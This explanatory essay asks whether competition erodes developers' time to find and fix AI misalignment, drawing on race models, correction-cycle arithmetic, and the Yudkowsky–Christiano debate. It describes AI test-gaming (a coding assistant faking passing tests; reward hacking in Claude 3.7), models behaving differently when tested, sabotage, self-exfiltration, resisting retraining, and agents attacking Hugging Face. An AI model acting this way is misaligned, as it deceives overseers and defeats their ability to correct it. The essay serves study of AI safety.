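# Is the margin for correcting AI misalignment shrinking under pressure to deploy?

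## What a margin for correcting misalignment consists of

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Developers look for misalignment by testing the system and monitoring it in use, and they correct it mostly by further training. Their margin for correction is the time and the number of usable chances they have to find and correct misalignment before consequential deployment. Consequential deployment is any use of the system, inside or outside the company that built it, in which misalignment could cause severe or irreversible harm.

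People disagree about whether this margin is shrinking. Some argue that competition to field the best system leaves companies and states with less and less of it. Others argue that faults in AI systems appear gradually, starting with small failures, so correction can keep pace. The margin consists of more than time, and judging between these views requires knowing what else it includes.

### An everyday case

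A programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a program and tells it that the job is finished once the program's automatic tests pass. The assistant does not find the bug. It adds a few lines of code that recognise the tests and return the expected answers, so the tests pass but the program remains broken. Researchers call this reward hacking. The system was rewarded during training for passing tests, so it learned to pass them even when the program doesn't work, although its developers wanted working programs.

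*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Sam Bowman on Anthropic's research blog, describes a real instance. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, turned up signs of reward hacking on coding tasks. Anthropic adjusted its training methods, which fixed part of the problem, and released the model because it judged that doing so was worthwhile on balance. Bowman concedes in a footnote that the remaining shortcuts could make the model frustrating to use for coding. That frustration is tolerable, but the same fault in a system that runs experiments on a company's servers or defends its network could do much more harm, and the developer would still have to decide whether a partial fix is good enough.

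### From training to release

The systems at issue are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides their development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. In the third stage, post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. They typically alternate between post-training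 and testing until the results meet their specification. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

Much of the correction happens in this alternation because developers can repeat a stretch of post-training without repeating the months of pre-training that came before. A fault that began in pre-training would presumably take far more work to remove.

The fourth stage joins the model to other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The fifth stage is deployment. The sixth is monitoring, when developers watch the system in use and update it.

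A company can deploy an AI system without releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development, since it performs real tasks and produces value, but outsiders cannot see it. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them.

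### Why harm can begin before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that testing a model just before public release is too late to guard against harms that can occur earlier. Crash-testing a car before sale is early enough because the car mainly endangers the people who will drive it, but thieves can steal a powerful unreleased model and employees can misuse it in secret. A misaligned model used inside the company could also sabotage research, copy itself off the company's hardware, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR thinks some of this could happen even during training. It still considers pre-release tests necessary, but asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use.

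A model can also be riskier in internal use than in public use. Companies often give their own researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because it is more useful for research. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do.

The margin should therefore often be measured to a point before public release. Some developers have begun to act on this. In late 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or deploy it internally, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model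 release to focus on safety work*.

### Four quantities

The first quantity is the time before consequential deployment, which runs from when developers have something to test, possibly a half-trained version, to the first use in which a failure would be grave. The end point can be hard to identify. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no customers who need a stable version, so companies can retrain them and connect them to other systems continuously, without a launch day when everyone stops to check. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, similarly predicts that no clear gap in time will separate the arrival of AI capable of expert-level AI research from the deployment of powerful AI agents at scale. If that is right, some safety work has to take place after deployment, and the essay calls for layers of defence both before and after it.

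Developers can lengthen this time by pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei popularized the term in September 2026. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, quoted his estimate that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment.

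The second quantity is the length of a correction cycle, which is the time it takes to notice a fault, find its cause, change the system and check the change. Bowman described in some detail how this would work for an advanced model. Developers audit the model several times during post-training, using many methods at once. An audit may find a warning sign, which is an observed, limited failure indicating that a more serious one is possible. The developers then look for the cause by reading training logs and data, testing copies of the model saved at different points in training, or running small experiments. They rewind the training as far as they need to, alter it and train again. They repeat this process until the audits find nothing or repeated failure forces a change of plan.

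In an easy case, the repair means redesigning one reward or removing a batch of badly labelled data, while in a hard case each round discards a large part of an expensive training run. A cycle also includes the detection delay, the time between a system's misbehaviour and its discovery by someone able to act on it. Before deployment, a well-aimed test can keep this delay short. After deployment, it depends on who is monitoring the system, and some recorded delays from 2026 were long enough to matter.

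The margin also depends on the chance that a cycle finds and fixes the fault. Tests can miss the fault, or the repair can fail. If tests catch a fault three times in four and repairs work four times in five, the whole cycle has a 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, chance of success. A developer who gets better at repair gains little while the tests stay poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the world. Evaluation awareness contributes to this gap, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it otherwise would. One proposed remedy for some of the human failings is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like an employee's. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as the completed model,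 and to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

The last quantity is reversibility, meaning whether the developer can undo a deployment that goes wrong. If it can, some margin remains after deployment. In Bowman's scheme, monitoring after release gives developers more chances to notice a fault, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to searching for its cause. METR distinguishes using a model from possessing it. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, which ends the risk from that use. But the model's weights (its trained parameters) remain on the company's computers, and someone could still steal them. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights it has published, because nobody can recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as an agent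 leaking data.

### Carlsmith's distinction

While the four quantities concern time and chances, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) approached much the same problem through capability in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He places AI systems on a single rough scale of power, which includes both what a system is capable of and what its developer allows it to do. The same model therefore ranks higher with access to company servers than it does in a chat window. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

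Whether the frontier stays inside the range depends on three factors. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to see where the range ends and where the frontier lies. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back until the range catches up. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a fairly weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation), and they need the patience to wait until the way is clear (capability restraint).

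When a developer builds a model beyond its safety range, the margin is the time it has left to widen the range or change the model before consequential deployment. A long margin is worth little if safety research makes no progress, and a developer whose range already extends far past its frontier hardly needs one. People disagree widely about which of these situations we are in. Carlsmith grants that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might put no upper limit on the range. He also lists what his sketch leaves out, including the difference between building a system and deploying it, which is the interval the margin measures.

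Both the frontier and the range can move quickly. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. This is recursive self-improvement, and Amodei believes its beginnings are now visible. In the other, developers do safety research with the systems they can already trust, which widens the range and gives them safe access to stronger systems. If only the first loop speeds up, the frontier will soon move beyond the range. If the second keeps up, each correction cycle may become shorter or more reliable even as the time available shrinks. Correction would still take time, and as Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the amount of time available matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work.

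### A simple calculation

A small calculation shows how the first three quantities combine. It is only an illustration: the numbers are invented and describe no real model. Let *T* be the number of weeks before consequential deployment and *c* the number of weeks that one correction cycle takes. The developer then has

*N* = *T* / *c*

cycles. Let *p* be the chance that one cycle finds and fixes a particular fault. If each cycle has the same chance, whatever happened in the cycles before it, the chance that the fault survives until deployment is

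(1 − *p*)^*N*.

Less calendar time does not necessarily mean less margin, because shorter cycles can make up for it. With 24 weeks available, a 12-week cycle and a *p* of 0.6, two cycles fit. Each has a 0.4 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that the fault survives both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If competition halves the time to 12 weeks, only one cycle fits and the chance rises to 0.4. But if better tools have meanwhile cut the cycle to four weeks, three cycles fit and the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, well below the original 0.16.

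That result assumes the quick cycles are as good as the slow ones, which is optimistic when a team is in a hurry. If haste lowers *p* from 0.6 to about 0.46, three quick cycles do no better than the original two slow ones. If *p* falls below about 0.26, they do worse than a single slow cycle in the same 12 weeks.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the cycles fail independently. Tests resemble one another, and a model that recognised one of them as a test might recognise them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fault lies in a blind spot shared by all the developer's tests, where no number of cycles will find it. In the remaining 90% of cases the earlier sum applies, so the chance that the fault survives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064, or about 0.16. The same blind spot would raise the figure for the original 24 weeks from 0.16 to about 0.24, so the faster cycle still gives the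 lower risk. But faster cycles cannot bring the risk below 0.1, and even twelve cycles of one week each would leave it slightly above that. The developer may not realise that the tests share a blind spot, because none of them would detect a fault there.

Bowman warns that each time developers change a model because it failed a test and then retrain it, they put some selection pressure on it to pass that test, whether or not the underlying fault is gone. How soon this makes the tests unreliable depends on their quality and variety. He finds it plausible that a developer with excellent versions of all the methods he has in mind could repeat this process thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to make them unreliable. He admits that it would be hard to be highly confident of this, and he advises developers who need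 many rounds to introduce new kinds of test late in the process.

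## The argument that competition shrinks the margin

A developer that needs many correction cycles needs time for them, and those who believe the margin is shrinking think that competition takes this time away. Different people have supplied different parts of their argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Safety work costs time, which a developer could otherwise spend on making its system more capable or on releasing it sooner.
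2. Being first pays.
3. Rivals are close, so a developer that waits may lose its place.
4. Capability grows faster than the ability to check it.
5. Some failures allow no second attempt.

If safety work takes time, being first is an advantage, and rivals are close, every developer has a reason to cut its testing short. If models' capabilities also grow faster than developers' ability to check them, each new model needs more testing than the last, so the cuts do more and more damage. And if some failures are irreversible, a developer cannot make up for the lost testing after deployment.

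Most of the argument's premises are empirical. Researchers could measure how long safety work takes and how far apart the leading developers are. The claim that developers benefit from being first is partly an observation about markets and partly a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to check them. The last premise is true by definition for any failure that destroys the means of correction, but it is still unknown whether an AI system will ever be able to cause such a failure and how much developers can learn before then.

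### Why a developer would cut testing short

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each new model's risks, often run to hundreds of pages. He says that preparing them before release takes considerable effort that Anthropic could have spent on commercial advantage. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as careful, but the claim is plausible. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, also assumes that teams that follow safety procedures pay more and develop more slowly than teams that ignore them.

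The case that developers benefit from being first is strongest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect the first country with AGI to gain global dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop it. Rendall and colleagues oppose such a race, and they report doubts about the benefit of winning, including the view that espionage would soon erase any lead. But the argument that competition shrinks the margin only requires developers to believe in the reward, because a developer that overestimates it will cut its testing as short as one that has judged it correctly.

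Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* counts at least four American companies with frontier models. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers he knows believe their companies are trapped in a race, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). They believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. This is one man's account of his acquaintances, but it describes well how competition can shrink the margin even when nobody is careless. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise argues that teams that fully understand the difficulty of alignment may still be tempted to move resources away from safety in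 order to win.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

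The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage in capability *D*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. It would then win, with a chance of success just under *s* − *D*, and that is also what winning is worth to it. If it holds back instead, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. So the follower overtakes if

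*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader gets a payoff of *s* from winning, so it wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the safety of the top team. Lower levels, down to *D*, can also be stable if the leader expects the follower to cut its precautions that far. But the follower would not want to win with so few precautions, and the paper uses the highest stable level.

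With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, but it gains nothing by doing so because letting the leader win also pays 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win at just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get from letting the leader win. When the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

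The model puts safety and capability on the same scale, so we can measure both in time. Suppose complete precautions would delay a team by ten months. A lead of 0.2 is then two months, and the leader spends four months on safety. If the follower closes the gap by one month, the leader gives up two months of safety work, so at this level of enmity the margin shrinks by twice as much as the lead. But if the lead is at least *e* (five months in this example), the leader takes complete precautions, and a rival's gains don't reduce the margin until the lead falls below *e*.

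Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody knows in advance how the teams will rank. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that winning depends more on ability than on taking risks. For an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
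| No team's capability, not even its own | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own capability | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Adding teams raises the risk in each row. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer together, with the average lead falling from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

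In the model, more information doesn't always increase the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Their formulas do show that complete ignorance is always safest. But in the table, teams that know everyone's capability run a lower risk than teams that know only their own. The order reverses for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, whose risk is 0.33 when they know only their own capability and 0.42 when they know both. So the model doesn't support a general rule that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

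### Assumptions that could change the result

Safety may help a team that sells a commercial product, whereas in the race model it can only slow a team down. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to the model, arguing that teams may need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. For example, customers would rather pay for a coding assistant that repairs the program than for one that fakes its test results, so competition encourages teams to fix that fault.

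This objection applies only to faults that customers notice. A model might work well on ordinary tasks and misbehave only when it has wide access to a company's servers. A developer under pressure would have a commercial reason to fix the faults customers notice, but little reason to spend months looking for hidden ones like this. Competition could then improve the average behaviour of AI systems while leaving less time to search for rare and serious faults.

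The race model also leaves out customers who abandon an unsafe product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds this possibility. Teams divide the benefits of the market in proportion to their speed, but a team gets nothing if others discover that it has ignored safety, because nobody then adopts its product. Suppose a team can double its speed by ignoring precautions. Against a careful rival, it then takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If its chance of exposure is one in four, its expected share drops back to 3/4 × 2/3, or half. At any higher chance of exposure, the team does worse by ignoring precautions, leaving aside the extra cost of careful work and any prize for finishing first. This protection depends on how soon the fault is discovered, because customers who learn of it only after the race is over cannot reject the product in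 time.

Another limitation of the race model is that each team chooses its level of safety once and for all, while real companies watch one another and can change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. The level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm exceeds the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. This risk typically grows, and never falls, as that firm moves further beyond the safe level.

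Suppose that the safe level rises half as fast as capability can, and that two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if both stay at the safe level. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better at the safe level once racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 5% a year. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from either one on its own, so the firms may race even when both would do better at the safe level. At high risk, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has enough to lose that it will hold back without any agreement or law.

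This challenges the claim that competition must shrink the margin. If companies believed the danger was high, self-interest could restrain them. But the firms in this model know how large the risk is, while real companies do not. One company that thinks the danger is small can put the others at a disadvantage if they hold back. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Companies can keep this kind of secrecy by deploying models internally.

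*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether racing is in a developer's interest at all. It describes supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this view overstates the benefits of winning and treats the other side's decision as fixed, when racing makes the other side more likely to race too. If this is right, the pressure comes partly from a mistake and better information could relieve it, but the effect on testing stays the same until decision-makers are persuaded.

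### Amodei's case for slowing down

None of these models explains why the problem should be getting worse now, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at building their successors. Amodei wrote that if nobody restrains this process, it could outrun developers' ability to understand and control the systems. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models."

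His second reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The economic damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his view, commercial incentives can worsen these dangers by setting off "a race to the bottom".

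Amodei did not always think that slowing down made sense. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he recalls, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or about acting in the world, and studying them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, so researchers could use extra time to learn from them. This answers the objection that more time achieves nothing unless there is useful work to fill it.

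The forecast depends on capability continuing to rise quickly and misalignment staying about as bad as it was. Recent trends support the first condition, but successful correction would change the second. Counting from September 2026, his 6 to 12 months would leave room for two to four twelve-week correction cycles. That might be enough for a fault that developers understand well, but it is very little for one whose cause they have yet to find. In a post that Tom's Hardware quoted, Evan Hubinger, an AI scientist who has worked at Anthropic, did not doubt the company's effort but wrote that it still has no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

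*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason to doubt that the ability to check AI systems will speed up along with the systems themselves. Most research that helps people direct an AI system probably also helps them build a more capable one, so a better science of AI would make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. But there is no reliable measure of whether checking is falling behind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, and concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A constant gap may also have been dangerous all along. Amodei's claim that development could outrun understanding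 is therefore plausible, but he has no figure to show how close it is to doing so.

There is also a tension in his position. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can, because a lead gives them room to slow down. The race model supports this, since a larger *D* lets the leader choose more safety. But what matters to a company is its lead over its nearest rival. If two American companies are nearly level, they still put pressure on each other even when both are well ahead of their Chinese competitors. This is why his plan includes coordination among companies as well as among governments.

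### A single critical attempt

People might still be able to learn and try again after even a large catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, believe that a sufficiently powerful AI would leave no such chance. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default.

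As Adler describes it in a review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the history of AI at the point where a system could both kill everyone and resist when its developers change its goals. Systems before that point are too weak to do either. Developers can test their ideas only on these weaker systems, but the ideas have to work the first time on the stronger one, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct them.

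Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defends this with examples from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could repair its software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how it managed its battery, but accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers could not undo the mistake. In AI, the equivalent would be a fault that leads a system to resist retraining or shutdown. The developer could then lose everything despite having an excellent method of correction, because the fault would have disabled it.

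His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier missions, knew the physics and could test parts of the craft on Earth, but no test had reproduced those exact conditions. Yudkowsky accepts that this preparation helped, but argues that it did not help enough and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

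He also does not think that gradual change removes the problem. He imagines a French official in 1929 who feels reassured because a German invasion would arrive one battalion at a time. The French command expected German forces to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans got through fast enough to defeat France, which did not get to rebuild its defences and try again. A LessWrong commenter on the essay restated all three examples in terms of control theory, as systems that go wrong faster than their controllers can correct them. The comparison with AI misalignment is close because the margin for correcting it also depends on the speed of correction relative to the speed of failure.

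These examples show that a one-attempt project can fail despite careful preparation, but not how likely failure is for AI. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He also notes that nobody could learn from an extinction, whatever its cause, and that this alone is no reason for alarm if extinction is very unlikely.

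He also asks whether there has to be a critical attempt, meaning a first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. It might be possible to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system, and he thinks this is worth working towards. But the defenders would probably need powerful AI agents, and a large group of these agents might be able to disempower humanity together even if no single agent could. Developers could try to stop the agents from coordinating, but this becomes difficult once people can no longer follow what the agents are doing. Even without coordination, many systems might seek power at around the same time, for instance during a war. If the attempts were more spread out, people would have more chance to notice and correct each one before the next.

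Carlsmith adds that developers may not know when the critical attempt is happening. A company might plan to do its most careful testing just before that attempt, but if it cannot recognise the attempt, it has to be as careful with every model that might qualify. This testing delays releases, and competition raises the commercial cost of each delay. Getting through the critical attempt safely once is not enough either, because the company or a competitor may then build a stronger system.

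In its review of the book, Lawfare judges the central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Several of Yudkowsky's critics on LessWrong accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but dispute how much developers can learn from weaker systems and how well those lessons will carry over to stronger ones. One of them called this a quantitative disagreement and thought Yudkowsky's essay had no arguments that could determine the quantity.

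## The argument that gradual warning signs leave time to correct

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will have to get alignment right on a first critical attempt. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky conflates this claim with another, that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano rejects the second claim. Researchers can already study alignment failures in toy models, and they have standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet, so they can tell whether their methods are improving.

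The optimistic case assumes that capability rises without large jumps and that misalignment appears early, in weak forms. It also assumes that people notice the misalignment, that what they learn from weak systems holds for strong ones, and that someone with the power to act on the warnings does so.

Hardly anyone holds all five premises with equal confidence. Christiano defends the first four but is pessimistic about the last. A weak premise doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because good detection can make up for a short warning.

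### Progress without large jumps

People usually learn to build a slightly worse version of something before they learn to build the thing itself. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, applied this to AGI, arguing that someone will first have a slightly worse AGI that would already change the world almost as much. His test for a slow takeoff is whether the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. In a slow takeoff, a system able to overpower humanity would arrive after a long series of weaker ones. By then, he wrote in 2022, weaker systems will either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in "more boring ways".

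A common objection is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different power, so a small improvement in AI might also have a huge effect. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas developers select for usefulness at every stage. They are therefore unlikely to leave a nearly human-level system as economically useless as a chimpanzee.

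A more serious problem is that gradual change can still be too fast to correct, as Yudkowsky illustrated with the fall of France. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 50% chance that the same transition for cognitive tasks takes less than three years, a 25% chance that it takes less than one, and a 10% chance that it takes less than three months. He warns that these numbers are not robust. If each correction cycle takes twelve weeks, three years allows thirteen cycles and three months allows one.

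Christiano himself seems to have moved in this direction. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by him, raises his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability is for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. He had also become more confident that progress would be continuous, and his probability of a truly abrupt jump had fallen below 10%.

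Christiano's main reply to the worry about speed is that he expects AI systems to greatly accelerate alignment research by the time they can double the pace of AI research. But AI can shorten only the parts of a correction cycle that consist of work. If a fault appears once in a million uses, developers may still have to wait for those uses to happen.

### Slow adoption

Fast progress in AI would still leave time for correction if people were slow to use new systems in high-stakes work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of invention. They expect adoption to stay slow in high-stakes work.

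Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for predicting what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In most of these, institutions still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate every condition a complex model will face. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly been detecting treatment that was already under way. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to demand reliable performance in less critical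 work before they trust a system with consequential decisions. Each of these steps is a chance to find a fault before it does much harm.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objects that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and much of this use bypassed their institutions. The reply focuses mainly on three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own models, face little regulation, and can use a new model as soon as it exists.

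This objection is particularly strong for misalignment, because slow adoption by hospitals does not delay developers' internal deployment. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish their argument about slow economic effects from their argument about misuse, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse they rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but they admit that governments have done little to build it. Like an attacker, an AI system that misbehaved on its developer's network would not have to wait for wider adoption.

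### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) draws a different lesson from continuity, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by studying the current one in use. It calls this approach iterative deployment. It used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse.

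Public release exposes faults that testers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google had seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both faults came to light quickly and did little damage. These are the weak, early failures that the optimistic argument predicts, but they also show that developers can overlook something obvious until the public finds it.

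Some faults stay hidden even in wide use. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Laboratory trials of the fuel would not have shown its harm to people, which took decades of large-scale use to appear. He also imagines someone asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, so its owner puts the plans online, without having thought to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb, which they can. People can use trial and error to correct failures that occur during a trial, but not to discover which questions they forgot to ask.

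A release policy can also set the standard of evidence too high. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. No early warning could meet that standard, because if misalignment first appears in weak forms, the first signs will be ambiguous and the danger not immediate. A developer that waits for certainty therefore loses the time to correct that gradual progress was supposed to provide.

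OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 was a clear change of emphasis from 2025. It called for "extreme caution", promised that the company would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, and said that broader interventions were required.

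### Many overlapping checks

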